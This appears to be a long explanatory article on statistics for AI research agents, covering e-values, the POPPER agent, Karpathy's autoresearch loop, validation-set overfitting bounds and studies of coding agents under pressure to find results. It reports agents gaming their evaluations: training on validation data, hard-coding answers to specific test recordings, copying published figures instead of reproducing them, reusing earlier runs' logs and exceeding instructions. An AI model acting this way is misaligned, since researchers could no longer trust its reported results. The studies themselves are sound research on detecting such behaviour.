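Bayesian methods can also lead to a foregone conclusion. Mayo recalls an objection that the statistician Peter Armitage raised in 1962. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of an unknown mean as equally plausible. When the sample mean is two standard errors from zero, zero lies at the 5% point of the resulting distribution. An experimenter who keeps collecting data until this happens is sure to get such a result eventually, even if the true mean is zero.

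*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) adapts this objection to coin tossing, comparing the hypothesis that a coin is fair or biased towards tails with the hypothesis that it is biased towards heads. If the coin is fair, the evidence will eventually swing arbitrarily far in both directions, but so slowly that an extreme swing may not occur within the lifetime of the universe. In one run of 10,000 tosses, the evidence ratio peaked at 272 and ended at 3.7, and the paper describes even that much evidence as unusual.

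### When Bayes factors survive optional stopping

Bayes factors do better when the null hypothesis is a single exact statement, such as "this coin is fair". If the null is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the experiment runs. Hendriksen and colleagues give a short proof of this. A Bayesian who claims an effect only when the factor reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, whatever the stopping rule.

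Most null hypotheses are not so exact. "The method does not change the flattery rate" leaves open whether that rate is 20% or 60%, so a Bayesian has to spread prior probability over the possible rates. The bound then holds on average over that prior, but not necessarily for each possible rate. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that for some common tests, including a standard Bayesian t-test, the bound holds for every possible value of the unknown quantity if the prior has a particular form and the stopping rule does not depend on the unit of measurement. Stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 meets the condition on stopping rules, but stopping when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20 does not.

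The prior for the size of the effect also causes problems. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians because Bayes factors remain calibrated. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, among experiments that end with a Bayes factor of 10 for the alternative, the alternative is true ten times as often as the null. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated Rouder's simulations, sampling until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25 observations. His result held, provided that the simulated effects came from the same prior that the test used.

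De Heide and Grünwald then tried a more realistic check. Their example compares two fertilisers using a common default prior that allows for very large effects. For corn that normally grows to two metres, this prior gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser adds six metres or more. That is implausible, so they fixed the effect at a realistic 30 centimetres. The Bayes factors were still roughly calibrated with a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping they considerably overstated the evidence when an experiment stopped early.

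Some default priors cause worse problems because they depend on the sample size, other features of the data or the stopping rule itself, which leaves Rouder's check undefined. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only a Bayesian whose prior adequately represents their real beliefs can fully handle optional stopping. An agent that accepts a standard software package's default prior does not meet that condition, so a large Bayes factor in its report does not show that its choice of stopping point was harmless.

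### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values were designed for data that people check as they arrive. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the amount of money a gambler has after betting $1 against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler will have at most $1 on average, so a large e-value is evidence that it is false.

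The gambler can keep betting, each time staking everything won so far. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, call the running total an e-process and state the result that makes it useful, Ville's inequality. If *E*ₜ is the total after *t* bets and the null hypothesis is true, then for any *c* > 0

P(the largest *E*ₜ, over all *t*, is at least *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

A gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $20 would have more than $1 on average, and the bets would not be fair. This limit, Ville's inequality, holds even if the gambler stops at the first success.

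The flattery agent could use this by putting each question to both copies and keeping only the questions on which exactly one copy flatters. If the method does nothing, the flatterer will be the untreated copy half the time. The agent starts with $1 and bets each time that the flatterer is the untreated copy. A correct bet multiplies its total by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8, so the multiplier averages 1 if the method does nothing.

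| Questions kept | Times the bet was right | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | $1.83 |
| 20 | 11 | $1.00 |
| 30 | 19 | $2.74 |
| 50 | 35 | $20.78 |

The agent may look at its total after every question and stop whenever it likes. If it claims an effect only when its total has reached $20, its false-positive rate is at most 5%. It does not need to set a maximum number of questions. It also does not need to correct separately for earlier failures, because the total already includes those losses. In the 100-look simulation by Patra and Jha, an e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies. The rate can fall below 5% because Ville's inequality sets only an upper limit, which holds over an unlimited number of looks.

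The flexibility means the agent needs stronger evidence. A single test planned for 50 questions, counting only gaps in the hoped-for direction, would have required only 32 correct bets instead of 35. The choice of bet matters even more. If the untreated copy is truly the flatterer 60% of the time, the agent's total will reach $20 after about 150 kept questions on average. If the true figure is 55%, the same bet makes no progress because the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. The false-positive guarantee holds in either case, but Polson and colleagues warn that a valid e-process can have no power at all if the bet is poorly suited to the problem.

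Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, apply the same tools to choosing settings for trained models, such as how random a language model's answers should be. They test whether each candidate setting meets a required standard, instead of picking the one with the best measured score. E-processes let them stop collecting labelled data once the evidence is sufficient.

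### POPPER: agents that run a sequence of tests

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built this kind of betting into POPPER, a research agent named after the philosopher Karl Popper. A user gives it a general hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use for signalling. POPPER tests consequences of the hypothesis one at a time.

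1. A design agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables, but not the data.
2. A second model checks whether the proposed test really bears on the hypothesis, and rejects it if not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis code and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies its running total by it.
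5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a maximum number.

The formula for converting a p-value to an e-value is *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues' published figures for the ZAP70 example fit κ = 0.5, which gives *e* = 0.5/√*p*. Any p-value above 0.25 reduces the running product, and a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by only 2.2. With α at 0.1, the product has to reach 10.

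| Test for ZAP70 | P-value | E-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions with interleukin-2 proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect the gene's activity | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

The third test returned no p-value. The published final total is correct only if POPPER treated that failure like a p-value of 1 and halved the total.

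Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false-positive rate by shuffling the columns of real data sets, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They used a general benchmark, DiscoveryBench, and two sets of hypotheses about genes, one for each of the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. POPPER could run up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and up to five on the gene hypotheses. The permitted false-positive rate was 10%.

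| False-positive rate | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method, a classical way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and does not allow for optional stopping. Replacing POPPER's e-values with Fisher's method roughly tripled the error rate on two of the three sets. POPPER validated 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses in the three sets, and allowing more tests raised that share without raising the false-positive rate. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates and power similar to POPPER's on the interleukin-2 task, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster.

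These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 hypotheses. When Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's failures, the most common cause, in 36% of cases, was a misinterpreted p-value, an error that Ville's inequality cannot correct.

### POPPER's three assumptions

POPPER's guarantee rests on three assumptions, and an ordinary research agent can easily break two of them.

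The implication assumption requires that, if there is no effect, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true. Rewriting the hypothesis breaks this assumption. Suppose the flattery agent finds that the method shortens answers and counts this as evidence that the method reduces flattery. Answers may be shorter while the flattery rate is unchanged, so the agent can keep winning its bets even though the method does not do what the report claims. POPPER's relevance check exists to prevent this, and the error rates without it show how much damage irrelevant tests do. The check is imperfect. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, but human raters agreed for only 77%.

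If the agent instead rewrites the main hypothesis to fit what it has found, it also breaks the sequential-information assumption, which requires each new e-value to average at most 1 given everything the agent has already seen. In practice, the agent must choose each test before seeing the data the test will use. Suppose the flattery agent notices a lucky gap on the questions about politics and makes those questions its hypothesis. It tests them on the same answers and gets p = 0.01, which converts to an e-value of 5. It changes the scoring rule slightly, tests the same answers again and gets another 5. The two multiply to 25, well past POPPER's threshold of 10, but the agent has counted the same luck twice. If it had collected new answers for each test, each e-value would have averaged at most 1.

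The sequential-information assumption also requires that the agent's training did not depend on the data. That is doubtful for public data sets, because a language model may have been trained on papers that describe their contents. The shuffled data in POPPER's evaluation would not reveal this problem, since nobody has published findings about the shuffled versions.

The optional-stopping assumption is easier to satisfy. The decision to stop may depend on anything in the data the agent has used so far, but not on data it has yet to use. Rewriting the hypothesis or reusing old data does not violate this assumption. Even an agent that looked at the next result, disliked it and went back to its earlier total would stay within the permitted error rate, because Ville's inequality covers the highest total the agent ever reached. The inequality does not cover an agent that deletes a failed test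 and carries on. If POPPER had left the two unsuccessful tests of ZAP70 out of its product, the total would have been 123 instead of 30.8.

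## Does an iteration budget keep the search honest?

An iteration budget limits the attempts, compute or time an agent may use before it must report. It can reduce the inflation that repeated attempts cause, since an agent with ten attempts cannot report the best of a thousand. How well it works depends on what the agent learns from each attempt and on whether someone counts them all.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

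Karpathy released his training loop, autoresearch, in March 2026. The agent may edit one file, a training script of about 630 lines. A second file, which it may not edit, prepares the data and computes the score, and a third contains a human's instructions. The score is the model's loss on a validation set, and a lower loss means the model predicts text better. The agent sees each score and uses it to choose its next attempt.

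The five-minute limit makes the runs comparable, but it speeds up the search instead of restraining it, because the agent can fit twelve runs into an hour. VentureBeat reports that an agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then left an agent running for two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 improvements.

An agent in such a loop would find a few improvements even if none of its changes did anything. If scores differ only by luck, the hundredth score has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and adding up these chances gives about six new records in 700 runs. The 20 improvements found are well above that. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster, cutting the time it needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from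 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Changes that had only been lucky on the small model would not have done that, so at least some of the gains were real.

A user on the project's discussion page asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, leaving settings that worked only on that set. *Auto-research*, a post by the blogger adlrocha, reports that Karpathy acknowledged the risk and said "these things are fragile", because some gains from one session did not replicate in the next. Another user asked whether the drop in loss was large enough to notice, and Karpathy answered that the gains were "real and substantial". That reply is about the size of the gains, so it leaves the question about the validation set open.

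### Adaptive reuse

Suppose a validation set has 5,000 examples and a model's score is the share it gets right. A single model's score will be within 1.9 percentage points of its true accuracy at least 95% of the time. If somebody picks 50 models in advance, all 50 scores will be within 2.8 points of the models' true accuracies with the same probability. For 1,000 models, the margin is 3.3 points. Because the margin grows so slowly, testing many models picked in advance seems to add little error.

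These margins hold only if the list of models does not depend on the scores. An agent in a loop looks at each score before choosing its next attempt, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the data. Kahn reports that critics compared autoresearch to AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model settings. Karpathy replied that his agent was far more powerful, partly because it was "learning from previous experiments", the same ability that makes the reuse adaptive.

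As an extreme case, suppose an agent has to answer 5,000 yes-or-no questions about which it knows nothing. It submits 500 sets of random answers and sees each set's score. The best set will get about 52% right, which is the ordinary inflation from picking the best of many. The agent can score higher by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 500. The vote will score about 60% on these questions and 50% on any others. The agent never sees a correct answer, but each score gives it a little information about the answers, and the vote combines that information.

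### A bound based on what the agent could have done

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a bound from the theory of adaptive data analysis that measures how much an agent can learn from a validation set. Let *M* be the set of all the models that the agent could have ended up with, one for each possible sequence of responses from the validation set, and let |*M*| be their number. Let *n* be the number of validation examples and δ the permitted probability of error. If each example contributes a loss between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the validation score of every model in *M* is within

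√( ln(2|*M*| / δ) / 2*n* )

of its true score.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the score of one model chosen without looking at the validation set differs from its true value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). For |*M*| models, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most 2|*M*|e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

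This is the same calculation that gave 2.8 points for 50 models chosen in advance, except that the list now includes every model the agent would have tried if the scores had come out differently. Gelman and Loken similarly count the analyses a researcher would have run on other data.

When the agent sees exact scores, its fiftieth submission may depend on the 49 scores before it. Each score on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so the list can contain up to 5,001⁴⁹ possible models at that point. With the same 50 attempts, the margin grows from 2.8 points to about 20, which makes the guarantee close to useless. The agent's score won't necessarily be wrong by 20 points, but this argument cannot rule it out.

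### One-bit feedback

The bound is a reason to tell the agent less. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a scoring rule called the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly against the same data. The Ladder updates an entrant's best score only when a new submission beats it, and it shows the entrant a rounded number. Bertran and colleagues go further and return a single bit indicating whether the new model improved on the best so far. If it didn't, the agent learns nothing else.

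Their rule limits both the number of queries and the number of improvements. The second limit matters because even one-bit responses can leak a lot if the agent can ask often enough. The agent could resubmit its best set of answers with a single answer changed. If the response is "improved", the new answer is correct, and if not, the agent should keep the old one. With 5,000 queries, it could learn the answer to every yes-or-no question this way. With a limit of seven improvements, it would have to stop after correcting six.

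Bertran and colleagues work out a case with at most 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples. The first query always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. The agent's best model then depends only on which later queries were improvements. The model at the second improvement could have come from any of 49 histories, and the model at the seventh from any of about 14 million, the number of ways to choose 6 queries out of 49. Bertran and colleagues split the 5% probability of error equally among the seven improvements.

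| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

All seven margins hold at once with 95% probability, so an agent whose seventh model beats its first by more than about seven points has made real progress, whatever it did in between.

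The number of queries has little effect. Doubling the budget to 100 queries raises the last margin from 4.7 to 5.1 points, and raising it a hundredfold, to 5,000 queries, gives 7.1 points. Cutting the validation set to a quarter of its size has a larger effect, doubling every margin.

The researcher has to set the limits before the run starts. If they see that the agent made four improvements in 23 queries and then set the budget to match, the calculation leaves out histories that could have occurred, and the margin comes out too small.

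### Short prompts that reproduce the gains

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, mostly without the severe overfitting that worst-case theory predicts. Bertran and colleagues cite researchers who built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Scores were lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. A study of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle also found little substantial overfitting.

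Bertran and colleagues suspected that successful methods are simple to describe. A winning model may come from hundreds of experiments, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a learning rate. If a few words can specify the method, it can contain only a little information about the validation set.

The experiment used eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, images, a text corpus and human preferences between chatbot answers. Each had a training set, a validation set and a held-out set that no agent saw. The three agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

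1. An explorer edited training code, trained models and saw a score on the validation set after each attempt, for up to several hundred attempts. Its instructions were neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."
2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a compressor read its logs and described the method in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. A token is a word or a piece of one.
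3. A reproducer, which had never seen the validation set or the explorer's code, received the description and the training data and trained a model from them.

The reproducer counted as successful if its validation score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. With a description of either 32 or 64 tokens, it succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short description left out important details. A typical description for the film reviews named a small published language model to start from, an optimiser, a learning rate and a batch size. Reproducers given an empty description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions did contain useful information. In a separate test on the text corpus, a method with about 30 unusual settings could still be reproduced from a 16-token description, but not from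 an eight-token one.

The explorer's scores on the validation and held-out sets stayed close together on all eight datasets, which is the most direct evidence that it had not overfitted. The short descriptions help explain why, but their guarantee is weaker than it seems. The bound counts every possible string of 32 tokens as a description the compressor might have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, that gives a margin of about 19 points. Bertran and colleagues accept that their bound is loose. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, so a successful reproduction is evidence about the explorer's method but doesn't guarantee the explorer's own score.

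The one-bit rule does give a guarantee for the explorer. Bertran and colleagues reran all eight tasks with one-bit feedback, and the explorers matched or slightly beat the held-out scores of those that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, they computed margins with a sharper version of the bound, which accounts for the lower variance of scores near 100%. The margins were 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out scores were 0 to 1.9 points. An agent that chooses among quite different methods apparently doesn't need exact scores, because good choices improve the score enough to show up in a single bit.

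This assumes that the validation set can influence the agent only through responses to the agent's queries. As with POPPER, that assumption is doubtful if the agent's language model was trained on the same public data. Bertran and colleagues banned the use of pretrained models on ImageNet for a related reason, but they say that only data collected after the agent's training would resolve the problem.

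### Agents with access to the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the labelled validation examples in the explorer's workspace. They told it that its only objective was to maximise validation accuracy and that earlier agents had achieved very strong results. They also shrank the validation set on five of the eight datasets, which makes it easier to memorise. CIFAR-10 went from 5,000 images to 200, and ImageNet from 25,000 to 500. On two of those five, they also added wrong labels.

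The agents did overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out score. Agents on every task found that the quickest way to improve was to train on the validation data, either by mixing it into the training set or by switching to it entirely at the end.

These gains showed up as overfitting when reproducers tried to match the explorer from descriptions of up to 128 tokens. They failed at each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints. They also failed at six of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce is a strong warning sign of overfitting but not proof. The test works because "train on the validation set" is easy to put into a prompt but useless to an agent that doesn't have the validation set.

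The experiment changed access, instructions and often the data together, so it can't isolate the effect of the instruction to maximise the score. Access was probably essential, because every exploit that Bertran and colleagues list depends on having the validation examples at training time, and an agent that sees only a score can't train on them. The ordinary explorers made hundreds of attempts without overfitting noticeably, so a larger budget did not cause the overfitting.

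### A locked evaluator and a held-out set

The datasets in that study have thousands of examples, but economists often have far fewer. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Shin (2026) adapted autoresearch to a forecasting problem with 65 data points.

The problem was to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth into one. The simple average is known to be hard to beat. In 2019, Shin and Francis Diebold had proposed a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. It needs two tuning parameters, and they had no good way of choosing these in real time, so Shin gave that task to an agent.

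Shin's version of the loop has four files. The agent reads written instructions, edits one script, and runs an evaluator that it may not change. The evaluator gives the script only past data. A log records every attempt and marks it as kept, discarded or crashed. Shin assembled a held-out set covering 2017 to 2025 only after the search had ended, and he scored it once. He ran the search three times with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each time with a budget of about 200 experiments.

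The table gives the typical size of each method's forecast error as a proportion of the simple average's error, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| | Experiments | Changes kept | Error in the search | Error on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 42 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 61 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 46 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

During the search, all three runs beat both the simple average and the best methods from the 2019 study. On the held-out data, run 2 kept less than half of its lead, run 1 kept about 40%, and run 3 did worse than the simple average. Run 3 had scored higher than run 1 during the search, so choosing between them by search score would have picked the worse run.

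Shin traced some of the overfitting to particular parts of each method. Late in run 3, the agent began to blend its forecast with a second method. This and some smaller changes lowered the search error from 1.307 to 1.216 percentage points of growth but raised the held-out error from 3.037 to 3.244. Run 1's final method weights forecasters by their recent accuracy raised to the fourteenth power, an exponent the agent chose by trying values from 2 to 20.

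The held-out set has only 36 quarters, including the pandemic, so it can't support firm conclusions either. None of the three methods differed significantly from the simple average. When Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, run 3 scored 0.962 instead of 1.089, which would make it slightly better than the average. The safest conclusion is that run 2 probably found something useful and that the other two runs' results are uncertain.

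The budget of 200 experiments was also not a hard limit. A script restarted the agent whenever it ran out of memory for its conversation, told it how many experiments remained, and refused to start a new session once the log had 200 rows. A session already under way could go over, and the runs ended at 232, 228 and 201. The agents were told not to combine the 2019 method with others, but all three eventually moved beyond tuning it, and run 2 replaced it with a ranking of forecasters. The evaluator could not detect this because it scored any script that produced forecasts.

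Shin warns that the choice of score matters more than the loop. If the evaluator returned the p-value of the coefficient a researcher cared about, the same procedure would be "automated p-hacking". He adds that a held-out set no longer protects against this once a researcher checks it, revises the method and checks it again, because it has then become part of the search.

The log shows how the agent reached its result, provided that it describes what ran. An account published by O'Reilly describes a case where it did not. The author ran autoresearch overnight, and the agent ran 40 experiments, keeping nine, discarding 28 and losing three to crashes. A linter, a program that checks and tidies code, changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The agent never noticed because it checked the saved versions of its code. It used about four hours of compute on experiments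 with a setting it had not chosen, and the numbers looked plausible throughout.

### Two agents with the same loop

Bertran and colleagues used Claude throughout, as did Shin. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, compared Claude with OpenAI's Codex under the same instructions and a budget of 30 experiments or one hour, whichever came first. Each agent had three runs.

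The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given a rough automatic transcript of a recording, the software has to work out which verses the person recited and where each one begins, or recognise that the recording is not a recitation. The agents started from a program that did nothing, which scored 2.0, and a perfect program would score 0. The first study had no held-out set. The agents improved their programs on the same 258 recordings used to score them, and the report on each failed recording showed the correct verses.

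Both agents invented much the same algorithm. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, far short of the budget, with an average score of 0.078. It refused to write special rules for single recordings and described the remaining errors as unwinnable. Codex went on for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned the answer.

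Codex's lead was modest when Claude stopped. After 13 experiments, Codex scored between 0.026 and 0.044 and Claude between 0.062 and 0.088. Codex gained the rest of its tenfold advantage afterwards, largely by memorising answers, which the instructions did not forbid. A tighter budget would have limited the memorising, but it would also have hidden the difference between the two agents, since Claude stopped long before the limit.

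Askarbekuly and colleagues then ran a second study with preregistered hypotheses. They gave the agents 151 recordings to work on and held out 107. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out set, and gave each run its own isolated copy of the files. The memorising disappeared, but Codex still searched longer than Claude in two of its three runs and still scored much better on the recordings it could see.

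Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Claude's shorter, more general programs to transfer better, but Codex did better on the two parts of the score that concern identifying and dividing verses. It averaged 0.085 on the held-out recordings, against 0.121 for Claude, where lower is better. Codex's extra experiments brought its score on the visible recordings almost to zero and neither improved nor worsened the held-out result. Codex did worse than Claude only on the third part of the score. One of its runs accepted a recording that was not a recitation, and because the held-out set had only two such recordings, that mistake added 0.5 to its score.

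The study covers one task and three runs per agent, so the difference between Claude and Codex may not generalise. The second study changed four things at once, so we can't tell which of them stopped the memorising. Withholding the answers was probably a large part of the reason, because an agent cannot copy answers it never sees. With the same budget as before, Codex produced programs that worked on new recordings.

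### Restarts, parallel agents and small evaluations

A budget limits one search by one agent, but someone who dislikes the result can start another. If the new agent starts from scratch, this does little harm. In the case with 50 queries and seven improvements, running the search ten times and keeping the best result raises the final margin from 4.7 to 4.9 points. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will use a margin that is 0.2 points too small.

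A restart that carries information over continues the old search with a fresh budget. Shin's agents were designed to read the log and the code history at the start of each session, and he counted all of their experiments together. In the Quran study, nobody planned for information to carry over, but a Codex run used a shared code repository to read the first study's logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Claude also twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Askarbekuly and colleagues threw out the contaminated runs and repeated them, but a budget of 30 experiments would have done little to limit the search if each run could start from the previous run's findings.

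Agents that work in parallel raise the same problem on a larger scale. Karpathy wants autoresearch to "emulate a research community" of agents, and others have already started. VentureBeat describes 35 agents on a peer-to-peer network that ran 333 experiments in one night. One agent found that initialising the model differently reduced the loss by 21%, and 23 others did the same within hours. O'Reilly mentions a team that scaled the loop to 16 GPUs and 910 experiments.

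The guarantee is much weaker when parallel agents share their results. Suppose 35 agents each have the one-bit budget of 50 queries and seven improvements, on the same 5,000 examples. If they work separately and somebody picks the best model at the end, the margin rises from 4.7 to about 5.1 points. If they share every response, any agent's next model may depend on all 35 histories, and the margin rises to about 24 points. No agent exceeds its budget in either case. Sharing helps the agents learn from each other, so a fresh held-out set at the end is a better remedy than keeping them separate.

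A budget also cannot make up for a small evaluation. In the flattery example from earlier, the agent scores each attempt on 200 questions. Under the one-bit rule, with 50 queries and seven improvements, the margin is about 12 points at the first improvement and 23 at the last, so a method that seemed to cut the flattery rate from 40% to 25% might have done nothing. The agent would need many more questions or a budget of very few attempts. Testing the final model once on 200 new questions gives a margin of just under 10 points, however long the search was, but that is still too wide to confirm a modest improvement.

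Luck in training is a separate problem that neither the one-bit rule nor a held-out set removes. Both apply to the trained model that the agent submitted, and the same method may do worse when retrained with a new seed.

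## Do agents search for the wanted answer when pressed to find it?

An iteration budget limits how long an agent can search, but what the agent searches for depends on the researcher's request. In the flattery example, the researcher hopes the method works and could convey that in at least three ways. They could give a directional hint by sharing what they believe, for instance that the method looked promising in earlier work. They could demand significance by saying they need a result such as p below 0.05. Or they could explicitly ask the agent to search, trying other reasonable ways of scoring the answers and keeping those that favour the method.

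In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) distinguish an analyst's intelligence from its integrity. Intelligence is the ability to reach correct conclusions, and integrity is the stability of those conclusions when someone adds irrelevant cues about the desired outcome. They argue that, in theory, a more capable model could have either more integrity or less. Three groups tested this in 2026 by changing what they told coding agents while keeping the data the same.

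### Telling the agent what the researcher believes

In an earlier project, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the task to Claude Code and Codex. Each agent did it 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, with no human help and no memory of other runs. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 of its 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex in 3. Eight of 72 human teams had reached the same conclusion.

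Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the runs with an opening line that cast the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, very slightly away from the hypothesis. Support verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Both changes are within sampling noise, but with only 20 runs, Claude Code's figures are compatible with anything from a small fall in its support rate to a rise of nearly 40 percentage points.

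The agents changed their methods. Claude Code added countries such as Italy and Austria and simplified its models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and made its models more elaborate. These changes did not resemble the choices that separate human teams with different politics. The 24 most anti-immigration human teams had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for 24 neutral teams, though two teams in each group declared support. The original project found only a weak link between the teams' prior beliefs and their results, but a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau found a substantial one.

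Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested beliefs on a larger scale. (Theirs is a different study from the one on short prompts by Bertran, Roth and Wu.) They used four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from the Qwen family, and three datasets:

- records of football matches, to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players
- a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, to test whether it lengthens the time they need for a task
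- an American election survey, to test whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy views

The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate and left the rest of the analysis to the agent. They varied its persona, the attitude the prompt told it to take. One persona suspected that the hypothesis was false. Another was already convinced that it was true and had a manuscript for a top journal that depended on the analysis, but still had to follow sound practice. Agents with these two personas differed modestly in how often they found support for the hypothesis.

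A hint can also come from the agent's files. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, tested whether Claude Code and Codex could reproduce 221 results from 54 papers using the original data and code. Ten of the results couldn't be reproduced because material was missing, and both agents correctly reported this every time. When the researchers added the published paper to the folder, Claude Code's success rate on those ten fell to 63% (11 errors in 30 attempts over three runs) and Codex's to 90% (3 errors in 30), because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper. Copying is closer to fabrication than to p-hacking, since the agents didn't try a series of analyses.

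### Demanding a significant result

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) applied pressure more directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* They had the two agents reanalyse the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. Each agent ran each prompt ten times per study, for a total of 640 sessions. Null results suit this test because an honest analysis should find little or no effect, so a large estimate is suspicious.

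Most kinds of pressure did not make the agents search for the wanted answer. Balani and Panda (2026), who built on this experiment in *Reporting Under Pressure*, report that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and even under an explicit request for significant results. The agents refused such direct requests on the grounds that they were scientific misconduct. This is plausibly because a demand for significance closely resembles the textbook description of p-hacking, which will have appeared many times in a language model's training data.

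Balani and Panda's own experiment gave a model a written summary of results instead of the data, so pressure could change only its interpretation. The four summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect that vanished after controlling for response length, a null result from an adequate sample, and a null result from a sample too small to settle the question. The model received each summary with each of four instructions 30 times, and a second model judged whether its conclusions were factually wrong. The table leaves out the instruction to be completely honest, which produced errors only on the small-sample null (13%).

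| Share of responses with a wrong conclusion | Neutral instruction | Look hard for positive signals | Be extremely critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Effect explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null, adequate sample | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null, small sample | 3% | 100% | 70% |

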